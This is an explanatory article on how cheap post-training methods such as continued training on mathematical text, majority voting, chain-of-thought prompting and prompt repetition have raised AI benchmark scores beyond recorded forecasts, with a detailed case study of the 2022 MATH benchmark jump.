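# Unexpected AI capability gains from simple methods and refinements of existing techniques

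## What makes a gain simple, cheap and unexpected

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve mainly because developers build larger ones and researchers find better ways of building and using them. Some of these better methods are very small changes. Adding one sentence to a question, or asking the same question many times and keeping the most common answer, has raised the scores of finished systems by amounts that would otherwise have required much larger systems. Published forecasts of the resulting progress have sometimes been far off. How often this has happened, and whether it should change what people expect of the next year or two, depends largely on what "simple", "cheap" and "unexpected" mean.

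### How developers train and use a language model

Most of the systems in question are language models, programs that take in text and continue it. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, numerical settings that run into the billions. In pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage, developers run the model over very large amounts of text and adjust the parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) use the term "post-training enhancement" for anything that improves a model after pre-training. This includes fine-tuning and techniques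 that don't change the parameters, such as a better-worded prompt (the text a user gives the model) or a program that calls the model repeatedly.

Running a trained model is called inference. Every token the model writes takes computation, so an answer ten times as long takes roughly ten times as much. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "inference-time scaling", in which developers deliberately have a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. The report finds particularly large gains from this in mathematics, software engineering and science. It also finds that improvements increasingly come from work done after initial training, though larger training runs continue to help.

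Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The usual approximation, set out in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. By this formula, OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems used to score and compare systems, usually by the percentage of correct answers. Five points on one benchmark may reflect a greater advance than five points on another, so Davidson and colleagues convert gains into the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. They call this unit the compute-equivalent gain.

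That conversion is possible because more compute has predictable effects. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the average of $-\log p$ over the text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law when model size, data or compute grows, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The basic form of this scaling law for compute $C$ is $L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$, where $L_\infty$ is a floor, $A$ a constant and $\alpha$ a small positive exponent. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, ten times the compute would multiply the part of the loss above the floor by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. The slope differs from one setting to another, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on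 the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

### Three definitions

A simple method adds few new parts to a system that already works. Simplicity here depends on how much somebody would have to write, collect or train to copy the method, not on how clever the idea is or how complex the underlying model is. Majority voting, which submits the most common of many sampled answers, needs a loop and a counter. Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), one of the agent programs that Davidson and colleagues survey, needs much more. It explores possible actions as a branching tree and values each branch by combining feedback from the environment, the model's own evaluation and its reflections on earlier failures. Yet LATS requires no extra training, so a method can be cheap to set up without being simple. There is no agreed number of parts at which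 a method stops being simple, so calling a method simple is a judgement.

"Cheap" has a number attached. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, count a technique as a post-training enhancement if its one-time cost is at most 10% of the cost of training the original model and if it makes each use at most 100 times as expensive. They call both figures "very arbitrary" in a footnote. The 10% limit is serviceable all the same, and a cheap method here means one that meets it. The cost of each use is better kept as a separate figure, because the two costs matter to different people. Someone who wants to show once that a model can do a certain task will hardly notice a hundredfold rise in the price of a single answer, whereas a company that serves millions of users will notice little else. The estimates of Davidson and colleagues show how far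 the two can diverge:

| Technique | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of each use (multiple of ordinary use) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought: the model writes out its reasoning first | none | about 10 |
| LATS, on programming problems | none | about 80 |
| A verifier: a fine-tuned model that rates 100 candidate answers | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Toolformer: fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | about 0.1% | 1 |
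| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 10% | 1 |
| The same, with majority voting | about 10% | more than 16, or more than 64 in mathematics |

The Toolformer entry shows how such percentages are calculated. Its fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps of 128 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 262 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a 6-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about $10^{19}$ FLOP, compared with $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ for pre-training.

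The verifier exceeds the limit of 100 on the cost of each use, although Lifland and colleagues still include it in their list. Cleaned scientific text is exactly at the 10% limit. The cut-off seems to be based more on the techniques that researchers had already surveyed than on any natural divide between cheap and expensive. It is also relative to the cost of training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of around 50 million dollars for the compute that trained GPT-4, so a "cheap" addition to that model could cost 5 million. Their figures exclude human labour.

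A gain is unexpected if it falls far in the upper tail of a forecast recorded beforehand. The forecast has to be a spread of probabilities, because a single best guess doesn't show how unlikely the forecaster thought a higher score was. A reasonable threshold is the 95th percentile, the score that the forecaster gave a 5% chance of being beaten. Jacob Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks. His *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports results in the far tails for two of them, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Recorded forecasts can also show that progress was overestimated. On a third benchmark, which tests how well image classifiers withstand deliberate interference, progress was somewhat slower than the forecasters had predicted.

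Surprise expressed in conversation is weaker evidence. Steinhardt recalls being told, when his group released MATH, that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. The remark included no date or probability, so nobody can score it. He believes the median machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters, but acknowledges he has no preregistered predictions to check this against. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, he again described the experts' underestimates as anecdotal, except for the recorded ones.

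A score can beat a forecast without being above trend. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt calculated that the best MATH score had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, which would have taken it to 85.1% by the end of June 2023. He expected progress to slow, as it tends to after a first leap on a benchmark, so he set his median at 73% and his 80th percentile at 84%. A score of 80% would therefore have been below the trend but above his median, and a score exactly on the trend would have been in the top fifth of his distribution.

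A large gain is also not necessarily unexpected. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares a survey's median forecasts with the outcomes. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% to 40.7%, and the median forecast was 40%. On Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity competition tasks, the score rose from 35% to 82%, and the median forecast was 62%. Forecasters clearly underestimated progress on Cybench, but the median alone is not enough to tell whether 82% was in the far tail of their forecasts. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, they overestimated progress, with a median forecast of 88% and an outcome of 80.9%.

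### New methods, refinements and scale

Scaling up means running the same recipe with more parameters, data or compute. A new method adds an operation the recipe lacked, and a refinement improves how an existing operation is done. Asking a model to write out its reasoning was a new method, and "self-ask", in which the model asks itself follow-up questions as it reasons, was a refinement of it. Refinement can produce large gains without any single striking idea. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* reports that the developers of the open model OLMoE Instruct raised its average score on their post-training evaluations from 35 to 48 between two versions while leaving most of the pre-training unchanged.

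Newness is a matter of degree. Before the chain-of-thought work appeared, other researchers had prompted models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad", as Davidson and colleagues note. Better methods are also hard to separate from greater scale. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or data. By that definition, a method that halves the compute needed is equivalent to a doubling of compute. Some methods, however, save a larger fraction of compute as the amount used increases. Their benefit appears only as models grow, so observers can easily credit a new idea with progress that came from scaling up an old one.

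### Three hard cases

Asking a model to reason step by step is the clearest example of a simple method. The original version put a few worked solutions into the prompt. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) replaced these with the words "Let's think step by step" before each answer and found significantly better results on arithmetic, symbolic and logical problems. The method has no upfront cost, but each use costs up to about ten times as much. It is harder to assess whether the gain was unexpected, because Steinhardt's forecasters gave probabilities for benchmark scores and weren't asked about this prompt. Any recorded surprise was therefore about the score that the prompt helped raise. The gain also tends to be larger in larger models. Pre-training at scale had produced the abilities, but they were latent, meaning that the model could show them under the right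 conditions but did not in ordinary use.

The change from recurrent networks to the Transformer was not cheap under the 10% rule. A recurrent network, typically an LSTM, reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The Transformer replaces the summary with attention, which lets the model draw directly on any earlier token. Although this can be described as swapping a single part, developers can't add attention to a finished LSTM for a tenth of its training cost. They have to train a new model from the beginning. The Transformer does greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss, especially at larger scale, so it belongs with improvements to pre-training, which are measured by how much compute they save. Small, inexpensive experiments can suggest such a saving, but confirming it is harder. The newsletter post cites a researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 as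 describing many innovations that look good at small scale but not at large scale.

Some reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning meet this standard, and others do not. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a scoring rule rewards some attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way from a pre-trained model, with no fine-tuning on worked examples. The method had unusually few parts for its effect. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists just two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for marking off the reasoning in the required format. The model learned to reconsider its steps and try other approaches, although its writing was hard to read and mixed languages.

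Whether the method is cheap depends on the year. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one processor) for pre-training and 5,000, or about 0.2% as many, for post-training. Part of that post-training transferred reasoning ability from DeepSeek's R1 models, and counts of training compute typically leave out the compute used to train the teacher models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts post-training compute at more than 10% of pre-training compute, which is above the cut-off. The method had also become more complex. It began with two rewards, and by then it included separately trained specialist models for six domains and four additions to keep the reinforcement learning stable, one of which discards unsuccessful attempts that have drifted too far from the model's current behaviour. Outsiders can seldom tell how much post-training compute other companies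 use, because developers publish little about it.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey that Epoch AI reported. Even so, the survey's median forecast for 2025 was within a percentage point of the result.

### An argument for taking high outcomes more seriously

The argument below about what these gains mean for forecasting is reconstructed from the work of several authors, none of whom states it in full.

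1. Cheap methods have produced large gains that recorded forecasts missed.
2. Measured fairly, the gains are large and hold for the strongest models.
3. More such gains remain for researchers to find or apply.
4. The usual forecasts do not already include them.

Therefore near-term forecasts should give more weight to high outcomes.

Steinhardt's contest recorded the forecasting errors, but it does not by itself show that cheap methods caused them, since the models of 2022 were also larger than those of 2021. The main source on the size of the gains is the survey by Davidson and colleagues, who drew on other researchers' published results and say they are not very confident in any individual estimate. Lifland and colleagues add that papers tend to showcase the tasks on which a method does best, and they cite later data in which chain of thought helped much less than it had at first. A technique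 might also look strong only because its inventors compared it with a poorly tuned older one.

Authors disagree most openly about how many such gains remain. Davidson and colleagues predict that cheap enhancements will continue to improve models, because researchers keep combining old techniques and improving on earlier versions. The Gradient Updates post expresses doubt about a more ambitious goal, big capability gains without more training compute, because researchers would presumably have found such innovations already if they were easy. This objection is stronger against undiscovered ideas than against known ones that developers have yet to apply.

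A forecast may already include gains from cheap methods, which is easy to overlook. A trend line fitted to past scores reflects whatever these methods contributed to those scores, so it misses future gains from them only if they start to arrive faster or work better than before. Some forecasters also estimate these gains separately. For his 2023 forecast on MATH, Steinhardt listed improvements that were still within easy reach, including fine-tuning on more data and a better way than majority voting to choose between answers. He put the median gain from such improvements at 21 points, provided that some large organisation tried. Raising such a forecast again to allow for cheap methods would count them twice.

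## The 2022 jump on the MATH benchmark

MATH contains about 12,500 high-school competition problems, including 5,000 in the test set. When Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues published it in 2021, the best system answered 6.9% of the test problems correctly. They also gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and had to calculate by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 and missed the other two because of small arithmetic errors.

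### The forecasts of 2021

In August 2021 Steinhardt's group at Berkeley opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. A score counted if a paper or an AI company had reported it and the system had not trained on the test problems. For MATH, the central estimates were 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%. Steinhardt found the predicted progress startlingly fast, and wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. Eli Lifland, who took part, predicted slower progress than the crowd on all four benchmarks.

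| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | classifying images that an attacker has altered | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

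The MATH and MMLU results fell in the far tails of the forecasts, but the other two were within the range that forecasters considered plausible. The MMLU record came from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with a better balance between size and training data, so the unexpected gain on MMLU came more from pre-training than from any simple technique added to a model.

The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva, and Google announced the result on the day the forecasts resolved. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. Until then, the published record was 6.9%, set by a fine-tuned version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, although companies had since built models hundreds of times larger. If Google had waited a day, the forecasters would have been about six points too optimistic.

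Before Minerva appeared, anyone with a suitable prompt and access to davinci-002, OpenAI's latest public model at the time, could have beaten the forecast of 12.7%. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), the paper that presents Minerva, reports that davinci-002 scored 19.1% with no extra training by the Minerva team.

### How Minerva reached 50.3%

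In Google's announcement of Minerva, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) describe a common belief that machines would need major advances in architecture and training to solve such problems, or tools such as a Python interpreter, or possibly a deeper change of paradigm. Minerva used no new architecture and no tools. Google took versions of PaLM, its general-purpose language model, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and continued their pre-training on technical text.

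That text came to 38.5 billion tokens, 17.5 billion from web pages and 21 billion from scientific papers. The team found the web pages by searching for expressions in MathJax, a common format for displaying formulas online. Ordinary cleaning software often strips out symbols and formatting, which can turn $x^2$ into "x2" or remove it. Minerva's cleaning process removed most of the web page code but kept the formulas intact.

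For the test itself, the team used chain of thought, with four worked solutions in each prompt, and majority voting, with 64 samples per problem for the largest model and 256 for the smaller two. The scores reported by Lewkowycz and colleagues show what each stage added:

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
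| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The new record was 43.4 points above the old one. PaLM before further training accounts for 1.9 of those points, the further training for 24.8 and voting for 16.7. Steinhardt's figure of almost 17 points from voting for both larger models is right for the largest, but the gain was 15.8 points at 62 billion parameters and only 11.3 at 8 billion. Going from 62 to 540 billion parameters added 7 points with voting, as Steinhardt said, and 6 with a single answer.

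The models differed in extra training as well as size. The largest was trained on 26 billion additional tokens, and the 62-billion-parameter model on 109 billion. With equal extra training, size might have made a larger difference.

This breakdown has no separate entry for chain of thought because the main results include no Minerva run without it. Steinhardt relied on PaLM's results on other tests, where chain of thought had added about 40 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and roughly 5 to 25 points on other tasks.

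These figures help explain the forecasting error. PaLM without the mathematical training or voting scored below the forecast, even at 540 billion parameters. With both, the smallest model scored twice the forecast. The extra training and voting were therefore enough to exceed the forecast, and model size contributed to the margin. The effects of size and voting are not independent, though, because voting added more to the larger models.

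Almost all of Minerva's methods were already known, and it was built on an existing model. Other researchers had introduced chain of thought and majority voting, and had trained language models further on specialised text to improve them at programming and mathematics. Lewkowycz and colleagues describe the training dataset as the paper's main novelty. To build it, they refined the routine step of cleaning web pages so that formulas stayed intact.

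On GSM8K, the largest PaLM with majority voting already held the record at 74.4%, and Minerva raised it only to 78.5%. On MATH, the record still belonged to GPT-2, so Google introduced a much larger model, better data and majority voting all at once. Part of the jump therefore came from a backlog of improvements, and progress would have looked more gradual if researchers had published MATH results for each one as it became available.

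The extra training's share of the original compute depends on the version. Steinhardt put the new text at 5% of PaLM's original training data, which implies an original total of about 770 billion tokens. If all three versions of PaLM trained on that much, the extra training used about 3% of the original compute for the largest model, 14% for the middle one and 21% for the smallest, so only the largest meets the 10% limit. Davidson and colleagues' estimate of about 10% lies within this range. The largest model's extra training took about $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, more than a quarter of what GPT-3 took in total. This was a small addition for a company that already had PaLM, but it would have been very expensive for almost anyone else.

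One way the score could have been inflated is that the test marks only the final answer, so a model can get credit for faulty reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked the 62-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 random problems and estimated that about 8% of its correct answers had flawed reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level. Discounting those answers would lower the score a little, but the jump would remain.

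The model might also have memorised the problems. The team searched the training web pages for 100 problems that the model had solved with high agreement between samples, and found no matches. They also changed the wording or numbers in 20 solved problems and saw no clear drop in accuracy. Both tests were small, and the search did not cover the scientific papers in the training data. Still, the 540-billion-parameter model scored 65% on Poland's national mathematics exam, where the average in 2021 was 57%.

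The method has also worked outside Google. *Llemma* (2023) describes an open model made by continuing to train Code Llama, a programming model, on a mathematical dataset called Proof-Pile-2. The extra training improved its results on five mathematical benchmarks.

### A forecast built from separate improvements

In July 2022, Steinhardt's group spent an hour forecasting MATH scores for 30 June 2023. They listed ways to further improve Minerva and estimated how much each might raise its score.

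| Possible improvement | Expected gain (points) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A better way than voting to choose among sampled answers | 8 easily, up to 25 | the 62-billion-parameter model produced a correct, soundly reasoned solution within 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems, but voting scored 43.4% |
| More training on mathematical text | about 5 | the largest model had not seen all the available text even once |
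| A PaLM trained on more text for its size | about 4 | Chinchilla seemed about as good as a PaLM-style model four times larger |
| Better chain-of-thought prompting | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | many researchers were working on it |
| A larger model | about 2 | the step from 62 to 540 billion parameters had added 7 |
| Better web scraping and tokenisation | small | no separate estimate |

The figure of 4 points for a better-trained PaLM shows how rough the method was. An 8.7-fold increase in size had added 7 points. If each doubling adds the same amount, a fourfold increase adds $7 \times \ln 4 / \ln 8.7 \approx 4.5$ points. Steinhardt wasn't sure that anyone would pay for such a model, or for a larger one. He thought there was a roughly even chance that someone would add a calculator if at least one company published work on mathematics. A verifier had added 20 points to GPT-3's score on GSM8K,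 but he doubted that researchers could easily build one for problems as varied as those in MATH.

The more likely gains add up to a little over 20 points, in line with Steinhardt's median estimate of 21. His 25th percentile was 14 points and his 80th was 28. A 21-point gain from 50.3% would bring the score to about 71%.

He then extrapolated the past trend, which gave 85.1%. To allow for a slowdown, he guessed that progress would be 60% as fast as before, and again arrived at 71%. The agreement between the two methods adds only limited support, because the 60% was a judgement based partly on how many easy improvements seemed to remain.

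He also estimated the chance of no significant progress. Companies had published about 1.7 leading general-purpose language models a year since 2019. If such releases arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of none in a year is $e^{-1.7}$, or about 18%. For large projects aimed specifically at mathematics, he assumed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. Multiplying the two would give 6%, but they are probably correlated, and the developers of a new model might not test it on MATH, so he settled on 12%.

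As another check, he looked at the errors in Minerva's answers. He attributed about 15 points of the remaining shortfall to calculation mistakes, which looked fairly easy to fix. The largest model could probably get the right answer to about 80% of the problems at least once in many attempts, so a better way of choosing among its answers could in principle add 30 points.

Steinhardt combined all this by intuition and adjusted for his record of underestimating progress, which gave him a median of 71%. He then raised it to 73% because the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was at 74%. His final distribution ran from 55% at the 10th percentile to 90% at the 90th. Hypermind's median at the time was 64.1%.

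### What happened by June 2023

The best qualifying score was 69.6%, from *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, who had fine-tuned GPT-4. It fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, slightly below his median. He then estimated what had produced the improvement:

- 4 points from GPT-4's better balance of size and training data;
- 5 points from its being larger than Minerva;
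- 2 points from more training data;
- 8 points from fine-tuning it on step-by-step solutions;
- minus 1 point because it received less specifically mathematical training, 1.5 billion tokens compared with Minerva's 26 billion.

These add up to 18 points, the total Steinhardt states, but the two published scores are 19.3 points apart. The 1.3-point discrepancy matters less than the uncertainty in each entry. OpenAI had not published enough about GPT-4 for outsiders to know its size or how much mathematics was in its training data, and nobody had tested the five factors separately.

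The largest entry, Steinhardt's 8 points, is also the least certain. Before the main experiments, Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4 write solutions to MATH training problems, kept those with the correct final answer and trained the model on them once. They wanted solutions with one step per line, which are easier to check, and did not intend to teach the model any mathematics. Steinhardt based his figure on earlier work on GSM8K, where a similar procedure had raised a score from 74% to 82%, and the gain on MATH could have been quite different.

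If his breakdown is roughly right, the base model's share of the gain had grown within a year. Pre-training a larger and better model accounted for 11 of the 18 points, and one inexpensive round of fine-tuning for 8. For Minerva, extra mathematical training and voting had accounted for more than nine-tenths of the improvement over the old record.

Lightman and colleagues had also trained a verifier that chose among answers better than voting did. Steinhardt had thought such a verifier would be hard to build for MATH. It added about 10 points, close to the 8 he had found easy to imagine, but its training used data that the contest's rules excluded. Counting it would have put the score near 80%, above his median. His forecast thus looks slightly too high under the rules and somewhat too low as an estimate of what researchers could achieve.

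In August 2023, other researchers reported that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3% on MATH. Readers disagreed about whether such a score should count, since the competitions that MATH's problems come from do not allow calculators.

Steinhardt thought his reasoning had been good but not great. He had found most of the sources of improvement, but had reasoned as if a larger model would train on the same amount of data. He had also forgotten that a new system can be worse than the old one in some respects. GPT-4, for example, probably had less specialised training. Companies might also use effective fine-tuning tricks without reporting them.

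Obvious improvements can also remain unused because nobody has got round to them. In July 2022, for example, Chinchilla held the record on MMLU, but Minerva scored much higher on the 19 of the benchmark's 57 subjects that cover science and mathematics, with 75.0% against 54.9%. Using the stronger model for each group of subjects would have added $(75.0 - 54.9) \times 19/57 = 6.7$ points and raised the record from 67.5% to 74.2%. Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, lower than this combined score.

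GPT-4 raised the MMLU record to 86.4% with a plain prompt containing five examples. Researchers knew of several techniques that seemed likely to raise the score further, but had not formally documented results from any of them on MMLU. A forecaster who lists known techniques therefore also has to estimate whether anyone will apply them to the benchmark before the deadline.

### Pay, the interface and the forecasters' skill

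The surprise of 2022 would mean less if the Hypermind forecasters had done a poor job. They had little financial incentive to work hard, since each benchmark's $5,000 prize pool covered all four years and averaged about $80 per participant, or $20 per question. The platform also limited how wide a distribution they could enter on some questions, which could make a miss look more extreme. And many professional forecasters are more used to geopolitics than to machine learning.

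Steinhardt acknowledged all of this but still found the progress surprising. He had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, and its members could enter any distribution they liked. Minerva's 50.3%, reached in 2022, was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. The group had not given a forecast for 2022, but the score would presumably have been much further into its tail.

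He also pointed to Lifland, whose forecast had missed by more than the crowd's. Lifland replied that Steinhardt had reproduced his forecast for a different question, though the correct one was no better. Lifland hadn't made his MATH forecast as wide as the platform allowed, and thought it 90% likely that 50.3% would have exceeded his 95th percentile even with a more flexible interface. For MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the result inside his 90% interval. Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* reports that he finished 70th of 146 in the contest's 2022 round, slightly above average despite two bad misses.

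The objection about the interface is therefore reasonable for MMLU but weak for MATH, because a limit on the width of forecasts can't explain a central estimate of 12.7%. Low pay and limited skill are harder to dismiss as explanations, especially since Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again in 2023. Steinhardt later conceded that they had not seemed very good at AI questions, or perhaps had not tried hard enough. But Samotsvety had better pay and more relevant expertise, and Minerva's score still came sooner than Samotsvety's forecast implied.

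A reader of Steinhardt's assessment made a stronger criticism, that forecasters should have allowed for a wide range of outcomes because they had so little evidence about a new test. In 2021 researchers had published results on MATH for very few models, and hardly anyone had tried to improve them. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader thought that even a score of 80% deserved more than a 5% chance. He admitted that he was saying so with hindsight, but forecasters could have noticed how little effort had gone into the benchmark without foreseeing Minerva.

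### MATH scores by 2025

In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters expected the best score on MATH to reach 52% by 30 June 2025. The best score by 1 January 2025 was 94.8%, according to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). Forecasts made after Minerva were much closer. In July 2022, the Metaculus median for June 2025 was 88%.

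## Getting more from a model that is already trained

Majority voting raised Minerva's MATH score without changing any of the model's parameters, or weights. Several other methods that leave the weights unchanged have the model compute more before answering, choose more carefully among several answers, or connect the model to software that calculates or keeps records for it. These methods easily meet the 10% limit on one-time cost, but their benefits depend heavily on the model. Adding one well-known sentence to the prompt raised one model's score by 14 points and another's by two.

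### Chain of thought

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes. If it has to answer immediately, all its work on a problem must fit within that amount. Writing out its reasoning first gives it more computation, because each extra token adds another round. The model also builds on the text it has already written, so it can work out a subtotal and use it ten lines later, much as a person does with pencil and paper.

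Extra computation helps a little even when the model writes nothing useful. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately. It got 45% right, and 51% when the answer came after meaningless filler, such as a row of numbers. Earlier studies had found no such benefit for models released before 2024.

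Models can still do only so much without writing out their reasoning. In a later post, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, Redwood Research estimates that Opus 4.5, answering immediately, solves about half of the problems that would take 3.5 minutes for a typical entrant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition. This time limit has doubled every nine months. The human solving times are Opus 4.5's guesses, not measurements of people.

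Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, found a similar limit in language. They asked three models about sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". Without written reasoning, accuracy fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. The reasoning versions of the models were more accurate, though they sometimes overthought a question or refused to answer it.

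Chain of thought made a very large difference to PaLM on GSM8K in 2022. Newer models often write out their steps unprompted, because developers train them on large amounts of worked reasoning, so a request to do so adds less. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, measured the difference on GSM8K for three small models from 2024:

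| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | With worked solutions (best result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general-purpose | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |
| Mathstral-7B, trained for mathematics | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general-purpose but stronger at reasoning | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |

The sentence raised Llama's score by 14.1 points and each of the other models' scores by 2.3 points. Worked solutions, the original form of chain of thought, lowered the scores of Mathstral and Qwen. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating the style and format of the examples interfered with the reasoning. Qwen's loss is smaller than they say, because their text gives its best score with worked solutions as 83.4%, but their results table includes the 87.6% given here.

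How researchers extract a model's answers can matter even more. With one worked solution in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program searched its output for an answer in the dataset's own format, and 86.9% when it had to restate its answer as a single number.

Developers still commonly use worked solutions as examples when they report the scores of new models. If someone announced a technique that raised Mathstral's score from 74% to 84%, it would look like a ten-point improvement even if all it did was remove the examples.

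On some tasks, stronger models seem to gain more from reasoning. Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, describe a "wise get wiser" effect among 12 models. In one test, models had to pick the French translation with the right pronoun, which depends on the gender of a noun in the previous sentence. A step-by-step prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 92% to 97%, but it lowered GPT-4's from 95% to 88% and lowered the accuracy of Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model, from 92% to 87%. The test had only 100 items, so these results are weak evidence for a general rule.

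Other instructions about how to think also have drawbacks. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that asking programming systems to consider several approaches made them write 3.0 to 6.7 times as much reasoning, depending on the wording. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that telling a model it is an expert, another popular trick, lowered accuracy on MMLU in every version of the prompt tested, though it helped with some writing and extraction tasks.

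### Repeating the prompt and marking sentences

Since late 2025 researchers have reported gains from even smaller changes. Most language models use causal attention, which lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. If a prompt gives a list of facts and then a question, the model processes the facts before it reaches the question. Pasting the whole prompt twice gets around this, because the second copy of the facts comes after the first copy of the question, so the model can use the question when it processes them.

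In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested the effect of repeating the prompt on seven popular models, with ten tests for each. When the models were told not to reason, repetition led to statistically significant gains in 47 of the 70 cases and significant losses in none. At their significance threshold, chance alone would have produced about seven significant differences, split between gains and losses.

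The largest gain came on a task the team designed to show the effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to find the 25th name in a list of 50, and its accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gain did not come from length alone. The models' answers did not get longer, and they took no more time except on very long prompts to Anthropic's models.

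Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed nearly all of the benefit of repeating the question, leaving five wins, one loss and 22 ties. Models trained to reason often begin by restating the question, which has much the same effect as including a second copy in the prompt. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) analyses this habit.

Results from other groups mostly fit this explanation. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question made no difference on three question-answering benchmarks. If the second copy comes at the end of the prompt, the model still processes the passage before seeing the question. But in Redwood Research's test, repeating the whole problem many times raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%, the same gain as from filler.

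*Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested repetition on prompts that contain an image. Repeating both the image and the question raised all 12 models' average scores across 12 benchmarks, by 0.1 to 1.7 points. The improvement was statistically clear for nine models. Across the open models, repeating only the question added 0.3 points on average, while repeating both added 0.8.

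When the models could reason before answering, repeating the text helped less, as Leviathan and colleagues had also found, but the benefit of repeating the image and question together did not shrink. A model can restate a question in its written reasoning, but it can't process the image again after reading the question.

Filler may have become more useful as models have improved. Filler made of full stops did not help models from early 2025, but counting did help Opus 4.5. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop* finds that filler and repetition greatly help the most capable models answer questions that combine several remembered facts. Both results are for models that must answer immediately, which is not how people normally use them on hard problems.

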